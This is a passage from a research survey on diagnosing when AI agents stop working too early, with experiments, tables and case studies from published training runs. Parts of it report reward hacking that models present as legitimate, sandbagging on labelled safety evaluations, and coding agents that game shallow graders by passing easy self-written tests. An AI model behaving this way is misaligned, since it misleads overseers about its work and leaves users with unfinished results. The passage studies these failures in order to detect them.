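Stopping rates can also change over an attempt without any change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a stopping rate of 30% at every turn, and half are hard, with a rate of 5%. The overall rate is 17.5% at turn 1 but only 6.5% at turn 10, because by then nearly all the remaining attempts are at hard tasks. Comparisons between checkpoints (versions of an agent saved at different stages of training) should therefore use the same tasks and similar histories.

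The table shows an invented comparison of two checkpoints. Each count covers every turn at which the agent could have submitted.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No test has passed yet | 8 submissions in 400 turns (2%) | 30 in 300 (10%) |
| A test has passed | 40 submissions in 100 turns (40%) | 80 in 200 (40%) |
| All turns | 48 submissions in 500 turns (9.6%) | 110 in 500 (22%) |

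If only the mix of situations had changed, the overall rate after training would have been 17.2%. So 7.6 points of the increase come from the agent passing a test more often, which is probably an improvement. The other 4.8 points come from the agent being more likely to submit before any test has passed. The Price equation would measure the resulting fall in average length without separating these causes.

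"No test has passed yet" is still a broad category, and the two checkpoints may reach different situations within it. A more exact comparison gives both checkpoints the same saved histories and compares the probability each assigns to the submit command, which doesn't require running the environment. If the probability has risen, training has changed the decision itself. Whether that change is a mistake depends on what more work would have achieved.

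### Resuming attempts that the agent ended

Suppose a coding agent ended 100 attempts at turn 5, and 10 were correct. Researchers restore each attempt to its state just before the submission and make the agent continue, and 40 are then correct. If the extra work takes 15 turns, as in the earlier example of a penalty per turn, the chance of success rises by an average of 0.02 per extra turn. The agent therefore stopped too early on average, unless saving a turn is worth at least 0.02 of a success.

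The researchers should resume all 100 attempts, including the correct ones, because more work can also break a correct patch. Suppose 31 wrong patches became correct and 1 correct patch became wrong. The net gain would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 39 points if the attempts are independent. The interval would be wider if the 100 attempts came from only a few tasks.

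Sixty attempts still failed after extra turns, so the result doesn't mean that every attempt should have continued. It also doesn't show that training taught the agent to stop early. To test that, the researchers would have to give the same histories to an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint submitted at 20% of them and the trained agent at 70%, training made the premature stopping worse. If both submitted at 70%, the agent was already stopping that often at the earlier checkpoint.

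Which checkpoint continues the work also matters. Suppose the trained agent succeeds in 12% of the resumed attempts, while the earlier checkpoint succeeds in 40% from the same states. Submitting may then be reasonable for the trained agent, but only because it has lost the skill to finish.

An agent that submits a patch and is then told to keep working may conclude that the patch was wrong, so some of the 30 extra successes could come from that hint. Researchers can make the message less informative by sending it after both correct and incorrect attempts, but the agent doesn't know that they do this. To estimate the message's effect, they can also insert it into attempts that are still running and compare these with untouched copies.

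A better solution is to send no message. When Shen and colleagues resumed an agent, they gave it the recorded messages with "nothing added", so to the agent it was the same attempt. However, an agent restored to the moment before it submitted will often submit again. Researchers can block the submit command for several turns by setting its probability to zero. The agent then has to choose another action without being given any new information about its patch. It may still waste those turns, so a failure to improve is weaker evidence than an improvement.

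Restoring an attempt exactly isn't always possible. Shen and colleagues could rebuild the environment for only 70 of 94 attempts, because the others printed values that changed from run to run. Results from resumed attempts therefore apply most directly to tasks whose environments behave predictably.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting agents from work known to be unfinished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) did so with simulated tools. In the main comparison, an existing controller ended 40 of 66 unfinished attempts without enough support for the answer. A new rule, evidence-carrying termination, ended none of the 66 prematurely. Both systems also correctly stopped on all 66 attempts that were already complete, so the new rule didn't avoid early stops simply by always continuing. It was less effective at getting agents to finish the work. It carried out a successful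 recovery in only 18 of the 66 unfinished attempts, and 17 of these ended with a supported answer.

### Stopping attempts at random

Resuming attempts tests the points where the agent chose to stop. To test other points, the system can flip a coin at a given turn to decide whether to submit the patch as it stands or let the agent continue.

Suppose 200 attempts are running at turn 10. The system stops 100 at random, and 15 of their patches pass. It lets the agent continue the other 100 as it chooses, and 45 pass. Being allowed to continue at turn 10 therefore raises the pass rate by about 30 percentage points for attempts that get that far. Because the split is random, attempts with an early mistake are about equally common in both groups. This removes the confounder that remains when researchers compare recorded attempts at the same task.

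The agent's own stops could suggest the opposite, because it may have submitted mainly when it had good reason to think the patch was finished. If 60% of the patches it chose to submit at turn 10 had passed, stopping there would have looked better than continuing.

The forced stop should come without warning, because an agent that knows it has one turn left may rush to guess. If the task requires a written answer, the system has to ask for one, and the experiment then partly measures the effect of asking. The test belongs in evaluation because random stops during training would change the rewards the agent learns from.

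### Changing only a cue

If an agent has learned to stop in response to a particular cue, changing only that cue should change how often it stops. *Spurious Tool Use* applied this kind of test to cues for choosing tools. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, gives a short example program for detecting deliberate underperformance. It runs a model on 20 tasks with and without a safety-evaluation label, has another model score the answers from 0 to 10, and reports a problem if the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The program only illustrates the method and doesn't provide results about any model.

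For the coding agent, the cue could be the number of turns shown as remaining. Researchers could make two copies of one saved history and change only this number, keeping it high enough in both for the agent to finish the repair. If the repair needs only 15 more turns, for example, the copies could show 60 and 200, and the agent should make the same decision in both. Comparing 5 turns with 40 would be less fair because an agent with only 5 turns left should submit sooner, so a difference could reflect good judgement.

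Researchers could test whether the agent reacts to the amount of text it has already read by adding irrelevant output to the history while leaving plenty of room in the context window. If the agent then submits more often, that would suggest it uses the amount of text as a cue to stop, though extra text can also make a model worse at the task. Resuming the affected attempts would show whether they ended too soon.

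### Finding the best stopping point

Scoring an attempt after every step shows when the agent could have stopped. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved coding agents' patches after every step and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. The agents never saw the results, so the testing didn't affect their behavior.

For successful attempts, the table shows the median number of steps taken after the first correct patch and the median share of the attempt that those steps made up. The last column shows the share of attempts that later broke a correct patch and never fixed it, out of all attempts that reached one. The tests are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

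| Model and test | Steps after first correct patch | Share of attempt | Ended with a broken patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 | 36% | 4% |

Shorter attempts could therefore be an improvement for these agents. If training reduces the number of steps after the first correct patch and the success rate does not fall, the agent has become more efficient. If fewer attempts reach a correct patch, the agent may be giving up.

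Some of the extra steps are useful, however. The agents couldn't see the official tests, and they spent roughly half or more of these steps checking their work. When Qwen3-Coder reached a correct patch at any point in an attempt at a Verified task, its first edit was already correct 82% of the time. It solved 43.8% of all Verified tasks, so submitting after the first edit would have reduced that to about 36%. For Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual tasks, the solve rate would fall from 48% to about 25% by the same calculation.

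Cim and colleagues can't measure what an agent would have achieved after it stopped. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) addresses this by deliberately making an attempt run too long. The paper trains a model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports, using examples from a teacher model. The teacher didn't reliably stop at the right point, so the developers forced it to keep expanding its report. They scored every draft, cut the attempt off at the best one and relabelled the next action as "Terminate". They then trained the smaller model on this corrected ending.

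An agent should sometimes stop before its highest-scoring draft, because a later draft takes more steps and may score only slightly higher. *CaRT* (2025), which trains agents to decide when they have enough information, scores the answer available at each possible stopping point and multiplies that score by $\gamma^t$ to penalize the $t$ steps taken. Suppose five successive drafts score 40, 55, 62, 63 and 60. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per draft, the third draft's discounted score is 53.2 and the fourth's is 51.3, so the agent should stop at the third even though the fourth has the highest raw score.

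Picking the draft with the highest score also favours drafts that scored well by luck. If five drafts are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Scoring each draft several times reduces this error.

For the coding agent, researchers could extend many attempts at the same task to turn 40, test the patch after every turn, and average the results for each turn across attempts. The averages would show when further work usually stops helping. They wouldn't show when to stop an individual attempt, because at turn 8 the agent may have finished one attempt and only just found the right file in another.

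### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts can suggest why an agent stopped, and Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, helps people analyse agents' behaviour. *SHIELDA* (2025), a system for handling agents' errors, lists warning signs of stopping too early, such as relying on signs of partial success, simple local rules and shallow checks of the result. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent has ended prematurely if its last output doesn't meet the task's requirements. It also defines the opposite error, in which the agent keeps acting after giving its final answer.

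These definitions help readers label transcripts consistently, but a transcript can't show whether more turns would have helped.

Readers have trouble even telling what happened in a trajectory. *BenchShield* (2026) asked a language model to identify reward hacking from the task description, the trajectory and its recorded outcome. The model was right only 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts, which is worse than chance. To settle such cases, the paper also bases its labels on the grader's source code, records of how the attempt earned its reward, and the task configuration.

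An agent's written reasoning can help reveal a shortcut. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models and found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. A reader who looked only for a stated rationale would miss the other 28%. The models also often presented an exploit as a legitimate solution, so a reader could find the rationale and still accept it.

Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed attempts, then checked the labels by measuring the agent's chance of success just before and after each marked step. For 66% of the labels, the chance didn't fall. Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful attempts. A human reader flagged only 1 of those 10, but when 10 of the steps that reader had marked were tested the same way, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at 5 of them.

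None of these studies tested whether readers can recognize when an agent stopped early. Researchers could test this with resumed attempts, because they know which ones later succeeded. They could ask a reader to predict those successes from the original transcripts and trust the reader's other labels only if the predictions are good.

Audits during training can also check results instead of transcripts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits, using a grader that checked only the last two. Under ordinary GRPO, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Correcting the training with a full check of every accepted answer brought the share to 97.2%, and checking only a quarter of them still gave 95.2%. For the coding agent, developers could run stricter tests on a random sample of accepted patches, including the quick ones.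 This would catch a weak grader, but not an agent that quits tasks it could have solved, because the sample includes only accepted patches.

### Checking for faults in the system

A change in length can also come from a fault unrelated to the reward. In one of the T1 project's training runs, Yang and colleagues found that 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history had failed. The agent needed these summaries when its context filled up, but the requested length didn't fit the space available, so the system kept only a short fragment of the history. The agent repeated work it had already done, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more task attempts ran out of time.

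Someone looking only at the length curve could have concluded that the agent was learning to persist, or that the reward encouraged repetition. Yang and colleagues warn that a length penalty would have left the memory failure in place. It could have made matters worse by teaching the agent to quit. They recommend checking what the agent remembers after each summary and whether it repeats work whose results it has lost. Developers can confirm the cause by running the same checkpoint on the same tasks with working summaries.

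The table matches common symptoms with their rival explanations and a test that can help decide between them.

| Symptom | Rival explanations | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempts succeed more often in the pooled log | Easier tasks, fewer early mistakes, or extra work that does harm | Compare attempts at the same task, then stop some at random |
| Average length falls while reward rises | Fewer mistakes, less work after a correct patch, or quitting that the grader rewards | Compare stopping rates on the same saved histories and apply stricter tests to the patches |
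| The agent submits more often before any test has passed | Better judgement of its own patches, or giving up | Resume all of these attempts without a message |
| The agent submits sooner when it sees a smaller budget | Sensible planning, or a reaction to the number itself | Display two different budgets that both leave ample time |
| Many attempts end at the limit | Slow but useful work, or loops | Resume them with a higher limit |
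| Length rises but success does not | Lost memory, rewarded repetition, or harder tasks | Look for repeated work after summaries, then rerun the same tasks with working summaries |
| Tool calls disappear and reward falls | A broken tool, or a collapse in training | Run an earlier checkpoint on the same tasks with the current tools |

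## Agents that stopped early or stopped acting, and why

In two published training runs, agents almost completely stopped using their tools. Both look like breakdowns rather than learned shortcuts, and the published accounts report no test of whether short attempts had been succeeding more often than long ones. Most of the evidence that agents quit too soon while otherwise working normally comes from individual transcripts.

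### A coding agent that wrote its commands as prose

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one of these breakdowns in *LEGO-RL*. Their system trains coding agents inside existing agent software, such as OpenHands and Claude Code, and rewards a repair only if it passes the task's tests. In the failed run, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on 449 tasks in OpenHands. The table compares the first five and last five of the 29 logged training steps.

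| Average | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |

The reward on held-out tasks also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014. Attempts averaged 9.0 turns at step 17 and 1.0 at step 25, and they did not get longer again. In a typical late attempt, the agent took one turn and made no tool call. It wrote the shell commands it meant to run as code blocks in an ordinary message, which OpenHands did not execute. "Giving up" is a poor description of this behavior because the agent was still working on the task.

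The falling reward is evidence against a successful shortcut, which would have earned reward in training. An agent that never runs a command cannot change a file, so its attempt scores zero. Whenever another attempt at the same task succeeded, the one-turn attempt received a negative advantage, which should have made such attempts less likely.

That correction disappeared once nearly every attempt failed. At two of the last three steps, no task had both successes and failures, so every advantage was zero. Meanwhile, the penalty for moving away from a reference model had grown to about 150 times its initial size and dominated the update. These changes help explain why the agent did not recover, but not why it began to fail.

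Du and colleagues rule out broken task environments as the cause, because set-up failures affected at most 1.6% of attempts between steps 17 and 28. They could not rule out a mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. Both should assign the same probability to the same token, but their agreement fell from 0.995 to 0.851 at step 22. It first dropped below 0.95 at step 21, after the number of turns had halved, so the mismatch probably did not start the decline in turns.

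The average attempt fell from 18.9 turns to 9.0 by step 17. If shorter attempts succeeded more often during that period, that link could have started the problem. The published analysis does not compare success by length, and it had no success rates for individual tasks. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the agent lost the format it needed to act, for an unknown reason.

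The length curve alone would not have shown even that. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the software could not read the model's tool calls, a fault that training the agent differently would not have fixed. In the collapsed run, the software had read enough calls to sustain almost 19 turns per attempt, so a permanent incompatibility cannot explain the change.

Du and colleagues also used the same system to train a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,699 tasks in OpenHands. Its average number of turns rose from 46.6 to 83.1, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. The agent reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and looked at 6.9 files before its first edit instead of 3.5. Some of the extra work was useless, as the agent used up its budget repeating itself on 5.4% of the test tasks, up from 1.6%. This run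 shows that rewarding only the final result does not always shorten a coding agent's attempts. It does not identify the cause of the collapse in the failed run, because the model and the tasks were both different.

### A search team that answered without searching

A model can also stop calling tools while its output remains orderly. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to answer factual questions. A Leader divides the question into subtasks, Searchers look up documents and write reports, and an Answerer uses the reports to reply. One model with 4 billion parameters plays all three roles, with different instructions for each.

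In one version, the Searchers were trained with GRPO and rewarded only when the team's final answer was correct. The table tracks this version on a fixed set of 1,000 questions. The last column is accuracy divided by the share of attempts with a final answer, assuming that a missing answer scores zero, as it does in the paper's main test.

| Training step | No search | Gave a final answer | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered |
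|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% | 42% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% | 52% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21.8% | 22% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19.2% | 19% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the team went from almost always searching to never searching. It still assigned subtasks and wrote reports, but the reports no longer drew on any documents. In the final test, none of its 20,000 attempts contained a search, while 99.5% contained subtasks and reports. Its accuracy averaged 17.8% over seven sets of questions, down from 28.6% before training.

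The team may have learned to skip the search because doing so let it complete more answers. At training step 300, half of its attempts ended without an answer and earned no reward, however good the documents it had found. Skipping the search leaves more of the team's 12 permitted steps for answering. Searching was still more accurate on average at step 300, at 26.0% compared with the 21.8% the team later achieved without it. But answering from memory would have been the better choice if the completion rate had dropped from 50% to below about 42% while accuracy among completed answers stayed the same. The published checkpoints do not show whether this happened between steps 300 and 400. The 42% threshold is also rough, because the team may have finished mainly the easier questions.

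The team's reward may have made guessing more attractive in training than these accuracies suggest. The Answerer produced five candidate answers at a time, and the team succeeded if any of them was correct. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right, five independent guesses will include a right one 67% of the time. Guesses from one model overlap, so the real advantage would be smaller. Still, five tries probably help more when the answers vary than when a document already gives the answer. Sun and colleagues report this version's accuracy on separate questions but not its reward in training, so whether guessing raised the training reward is unknown.

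The best evidence about the cause comes from changing how the Searchers were trained. When Sun and colleagues removed the Searchers' training signal but kept training the other two roles, accuracy was 29.8% instead of 17.8%. Training the Leader and Answerer therefore does not seem to have caused the damage by itself, although all three roles share the same parameters. In the full method, a separately trained model scored the Searchers' queries and reports token by token. That team averaged 5.4 searches per question and reached 38.7% accuracy.

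The Leader also earned a bonus of up to 0.1 when the Searchers searched, but the searches disappeared while this bonus was still in place. Only the Searchers could write queries, and their own reward did not include the bonus. In a simpler team without a Leader, the Searcher earned a bonus of up to 0.1 for searching. It kept searching, and the team reached 36.1%. Giving the bonus to the role that decides whether to search may have prevented a collapse, but the simpler team could also have been easier to train.

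Sun and colleagues say that final-answer rewards failed to sustain searching in this set-up, but that they have not isolated the effect of each training choice. Their tables also do not compare the success of attempts with more and fewer searches before the collapse. The agent trained with OTC-PO stopped calling tools after training that rewarded correct attempts with fewer calls. Sun and colleagues' method did not penalize searches, so an agent can stop taking a useful action even when it gets no reward for saving effort.

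### When dropping a tool is the right response

Some agents use their tools so badly that they do better without them, so a fall in tool use is not always a failure. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show this in *PRIOR* with a model that answers questions about images and can zoom in or run Python code.

They first trained three copies of the model on different sets of 2,000 worked examples. Each set contained 500 examples without tools. In the other 1,500, the solutions used one tool call in one set, two or three in another, and at least four in the third. They then trained all three copies with the same 32 updates of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The last column shows how much access to tools changed the model's accuracy on the same questions.

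| Calls in each tool-using example | Attempts with a tool, before / after GRPO | Accuracy with tools available, before / after | Effect of tool access, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% / 75.0% | 59.3% / 67.7% | −0.3 / 0.0 points |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% / 20.8% | 47.4% / 67.7% | −14.7 / −2.9 points |
| 4 or more | 50.6% / 5.4% | 43.5% / 66.2% | −20.1 / −2.7 points |

The copy that had seen the most tool calls almost stopped using tools, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. Removing its tools before GRPO would have raised its accuracy by 20 points, so avoiding them was the right behavior. This comparison is stronger evidence than logged attempts with and without tools, because Hu and colleagues controlled access to tools and kept the questions the same.

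Their theory of tool use explains the direction of the change. For one question, let $u$ be the share of attempts that use a tool, $A_{\text{tool}}$ the accuracy of those attempts and $A_{\text{free}}$ the accuracy of the rest. The overall accuracy is

$$A = u\,A_{\text{tool}} + (1-u)\,A_{\text{free}}.$$

Suppose training changes each attempt's probability at a rate equal to that probability multiplied by the attempt's reward minus $A$. Adding up the changes over all tool-using attempts gives

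$$\frac{du}{dt} = u\,(A_{\text{tool}} - A) = u(1-u)(A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{free}}).$$

Tool use therefore grows only where attempts with tools are more accurate than attempts without them. Under the same equation, tool use is slow to recover once it becomes rare. If attempts with tools are 20 points more accurate, the share of attempts that use tools grows at a rate of 0.05 when that share is 50%, but at only 0.0095 when it is 5%.

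The equation describes idealized training that raises or lowers the probability of whole attempts. It applies even if the tool did not cause the difference in accuracy, which could come from an earlier misreading of the image. The experiment that removed the tools avoids this problem, but it measures the overall effect of access to tools rather than the value of a particular call.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the examples with many calls taught poor decisions because they contained little reasoning before each call. The average was 161 tokens, compared with 623 in the examples with one call. They therefore kept only 320 of the 2,000 examples in the set with at least four calls, favouring those with the most reasoning per call. They repeated these examples so that the model saw about the same amount of training text as before.

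After the same GRPO training, the new copy reached 69.8% accuracy with tools and 68.6% without them. The copy trained on the full set had reached 66.2% with tools and 68.9% without. The two were about equally accurate without tools, but only the new copy was more accurate with them. GRPO had thus taught the earlier copy to avoid tools it used badly, when better examples could have taught it how to use them.

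Part of the improvement came from other differences between the examples. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, lengths and numbers of calls reached 68.4%. But when Hu and colleagues cut much of the reasoning before each call from a larger filtered set, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though the questions, tool calls and answers were unchanged. This supports their view that the reasoning matters, but it does not show that more reasoning makes the model use tools more often. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the copy trained on the 320 examples used tools in 0.6% of attempts, down from 2.2%, and was more accurate.

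GRPO mainly changed whether the model used a tool at all. In the few test attempts where the copy trained on the most calls still used a tool, it averaged 6.3 calls, compared with 5.6 before GRPO. The experiment does not test a link between short attempts and correct answers.

### Efficient search and early quitting in KARL

The agent in *KARL* became more efficient and, in some attempts, more likely to quit. Databricks trained it from GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, with up to 200 steps per attempt in the main search task. On questions that a model answered correctly in all 16 attempts, the average length fell from 51.1 steps to 36.3.

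The researchers also examined 87 test questions on which the starting model and two later versions each found every necessary document in both attempts. The number of searches fell from 91 to 52 and then 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%. Most searches took place after the agent had all the documents, and training removed many of them. In incorrect attempts, the number of searches after that point fell from 134.0 to 56.5.

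The 87 questions are good evidence that the agent stopped wasting searches once it had the information it needed. They don't show whether it sometimes stopped before it had enough, because they exclude any question where the agent gave up before finding the documents.

Stopping earlier can help, as it did on a question about the publisher of a graphic novel. One of several clues was that the author had another name, which was also the name of a Star Wars character. The starting model found the right publisher by its fourth search, but it could not confirm the Star Wars clue and made 161 searches in that attempt without ever giving an answer. The trained agent could not confirm the clue either, but it answered correctly after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. Responses from QuarkMedSearch, the medical search agent, also became shorter as its reward rose.

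The trained agent could also persist. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable. The starting model used all 200 steps without finding the answer, and the trained agent found it at step 155. An agent following a simple rule to stop after a few searches would not have searched long enough to find it.

On a question about cricket, however, the trained agent gave up after 13 searches even though it had retrieved the correct scorecard. The question described a match through nine statistical clues. To check one of them, the agent needed to add five scores (33, 11, 31, 2 and 0) and see that the total, 77, was between 75 and 80. Instead, it decided that the match might be fictional. The researchers attribute this to a failure of numerical reasoning, a skill that the search training had not improved.

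The notes on the agent's eighth search also contain a possible cue for stopping, the phrase "limited steps remaining (195)". The agent had 195 of its 200 steps left, so it had no need to hurry. It may have reacted to the mention of a limit and ignored its size, but we can't tell from one transcript whether this made it quit.

The researchers sorted two attempts at each of 230 questions into six types of behaviour and found more cases of "Giving Up Early" after training. They suggest the agent may have learned a spurious correlation between shorter searches and correct answers. They did not test this explanation, and the way they counted cases makes the increase hard to interpret.

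The paper's rule for giving up early requires fewer than eight searches, use of less than 40% of the context, and no searching at the end. Any training that shortens attempts will put more of them within these limits, including some where further work would have been useless. The rule can also miss real cases. The paper presents the cricket attempt as an example of learning to give up, but it had 13 searches and fits the written rules for "Exhaustive Search, No Convergence", which covers attempts with at least ten searches and no confident answer. Its final label may have been different, because a language model could override the written rules when it was very confident. Human labels agreed with the rules about 75% of the time.

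Some of the paper's figures link length to failure. The starting model did worse on training questions that took it more steps, and most of the questions in the longest group were never solved. This comparison is between different questions, so difficulty could explain the link. In its incorrect attempts at the 87 test questions, the starting model made 134.0 searches after finding the last document, compared with 91 overall. Shorter attempts were therefore more often correct there too, but these figures also combine easy and hard questions.

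KARL's training compares attempts at the same question, so a difference between questions would not directly teach the agent to stop. For an attempt $y$ at question $x$ with reward $r$, the training loss is smallest when

$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r - \hat V(x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the attempts, $\hat V(x)$ is a baseline calculated from the attempts at that question, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move. The researchers also removed questions that the agent always or never solved. The link between length and correctness therefore matters only among attempts at the same question, and the paper does not report whether the shorter ones were more often correct in the training data.

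The training method could strengthen such a link through its handling of long attempts. When the context fills up, the agent summarizes its history, and training splits the attempt at that point and gives each segment the reward of the whole attempt. If $\beta$ is 1 and a failed attempt scores 0.5 below the baseline, the ideal update multiplies the probability of a one-segment attempt by $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. In a seven-segment attempt, the same factor applies to each segment, so the probability of the whole attempt falls to 3% of its earlier value. Long successes get a correspondingly larger boost, so the net effect depends on how many long attempts succeed. This calculation shows how training could lead an agent to give up early, but it isn't evidence that this happened with KARL.

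Summarizing its history can also lead an agent to a wrong answer early, even if it hasn't learned to prefer short attempts. In another cricket question, the agent was checking a chain of dates when its context filled up. It cut 108,881 characters of history to 1,131, keeping the statement that Kapil Dev had entered a hall of fame in 2009 but dropping the calculation it had been using to check that date. The agent then treated 2009 as settled, overlooked a document with the correct year, 2010, and gave the wrong answer after 15 steps. A log of lengths and results would show only a short, incorrect attempt.

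Resuming the abandoned attempts would show whether the agent quit too soon, but not why. To test the proposed cause, the researchers could check whether shorter attempts at the same question succeeded more often in the training data, rebalance the data to remove any such link, and train the agent again. If the agent then quit less often, that would support their explanation much better than a rise in one category of behaviour.

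### Coding agents that stop after easy checks

People who train coding agents report a more ordinary form of early stopping, in which the agent submits work that looks finished. Fu describes agents that reason about which tests the grader will probably run, write a few easy tests of their own, and stop as soon as these pass, leaving unusual cases untested and the real requirement unmet (*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*). Fu reports similar behaviour in office tasks, where agents hand over a barely acceptable document after very few steps.

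Fu gives no success rates or numbers of turns, so the size of the problem is unknown. His impression that it gets worse in larger and more capable models is based on experience, not a published comparison. He reports that forcing the agent to keep working, or giving it better examples to learn from, greatly improves the results. This suggests that some attempts ended too soon, although part of the improvement could come from the hint that the first answer was inadequate.

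Fu attributes the behaviour to reward seeking, arguing that the agent expects a shallow check and treats passing it as the end of the task. The transcripts offer some support, since the agents wrote about the tests they expected. But this does not show that they would have continued if they had expected a stricter grader.

Some of the evidence Fu cites also fits his explanation poorly. OpenAI found that training a model on capabilities alone raised the rate at which it mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero in capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding tasks. The model could have recognized those tests without saying so, but the figures do not show that it did.

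A simpler habit could produce the same behaviour. Fu cites a description of agents that declare a task finished at the first sign of progress, such as a passing test or an applied patch. An agent could learn this shortcut without any belief about its grader.

Fu distinguishes this behaviour from reward hacking because the agents do not alter the tests or tamper with the grader. But if reward hacking includes any high score earned without the intended result, it also includes unfinished work that passes shallow official tests. Fu does not say how often these attempts passed their official tests, so it is unclear whether they fit this broader definition.

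Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by Fu, calls a similar pattern "agentic laziness". The term covers stopping work prematurely, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. It does not identify a cause, and only part of it concerns trajectory length, since an agent can cut corners over 200 turns or give a complete answer after 5. A count of lazy attempts would therefore not measure how often more work would have helped.
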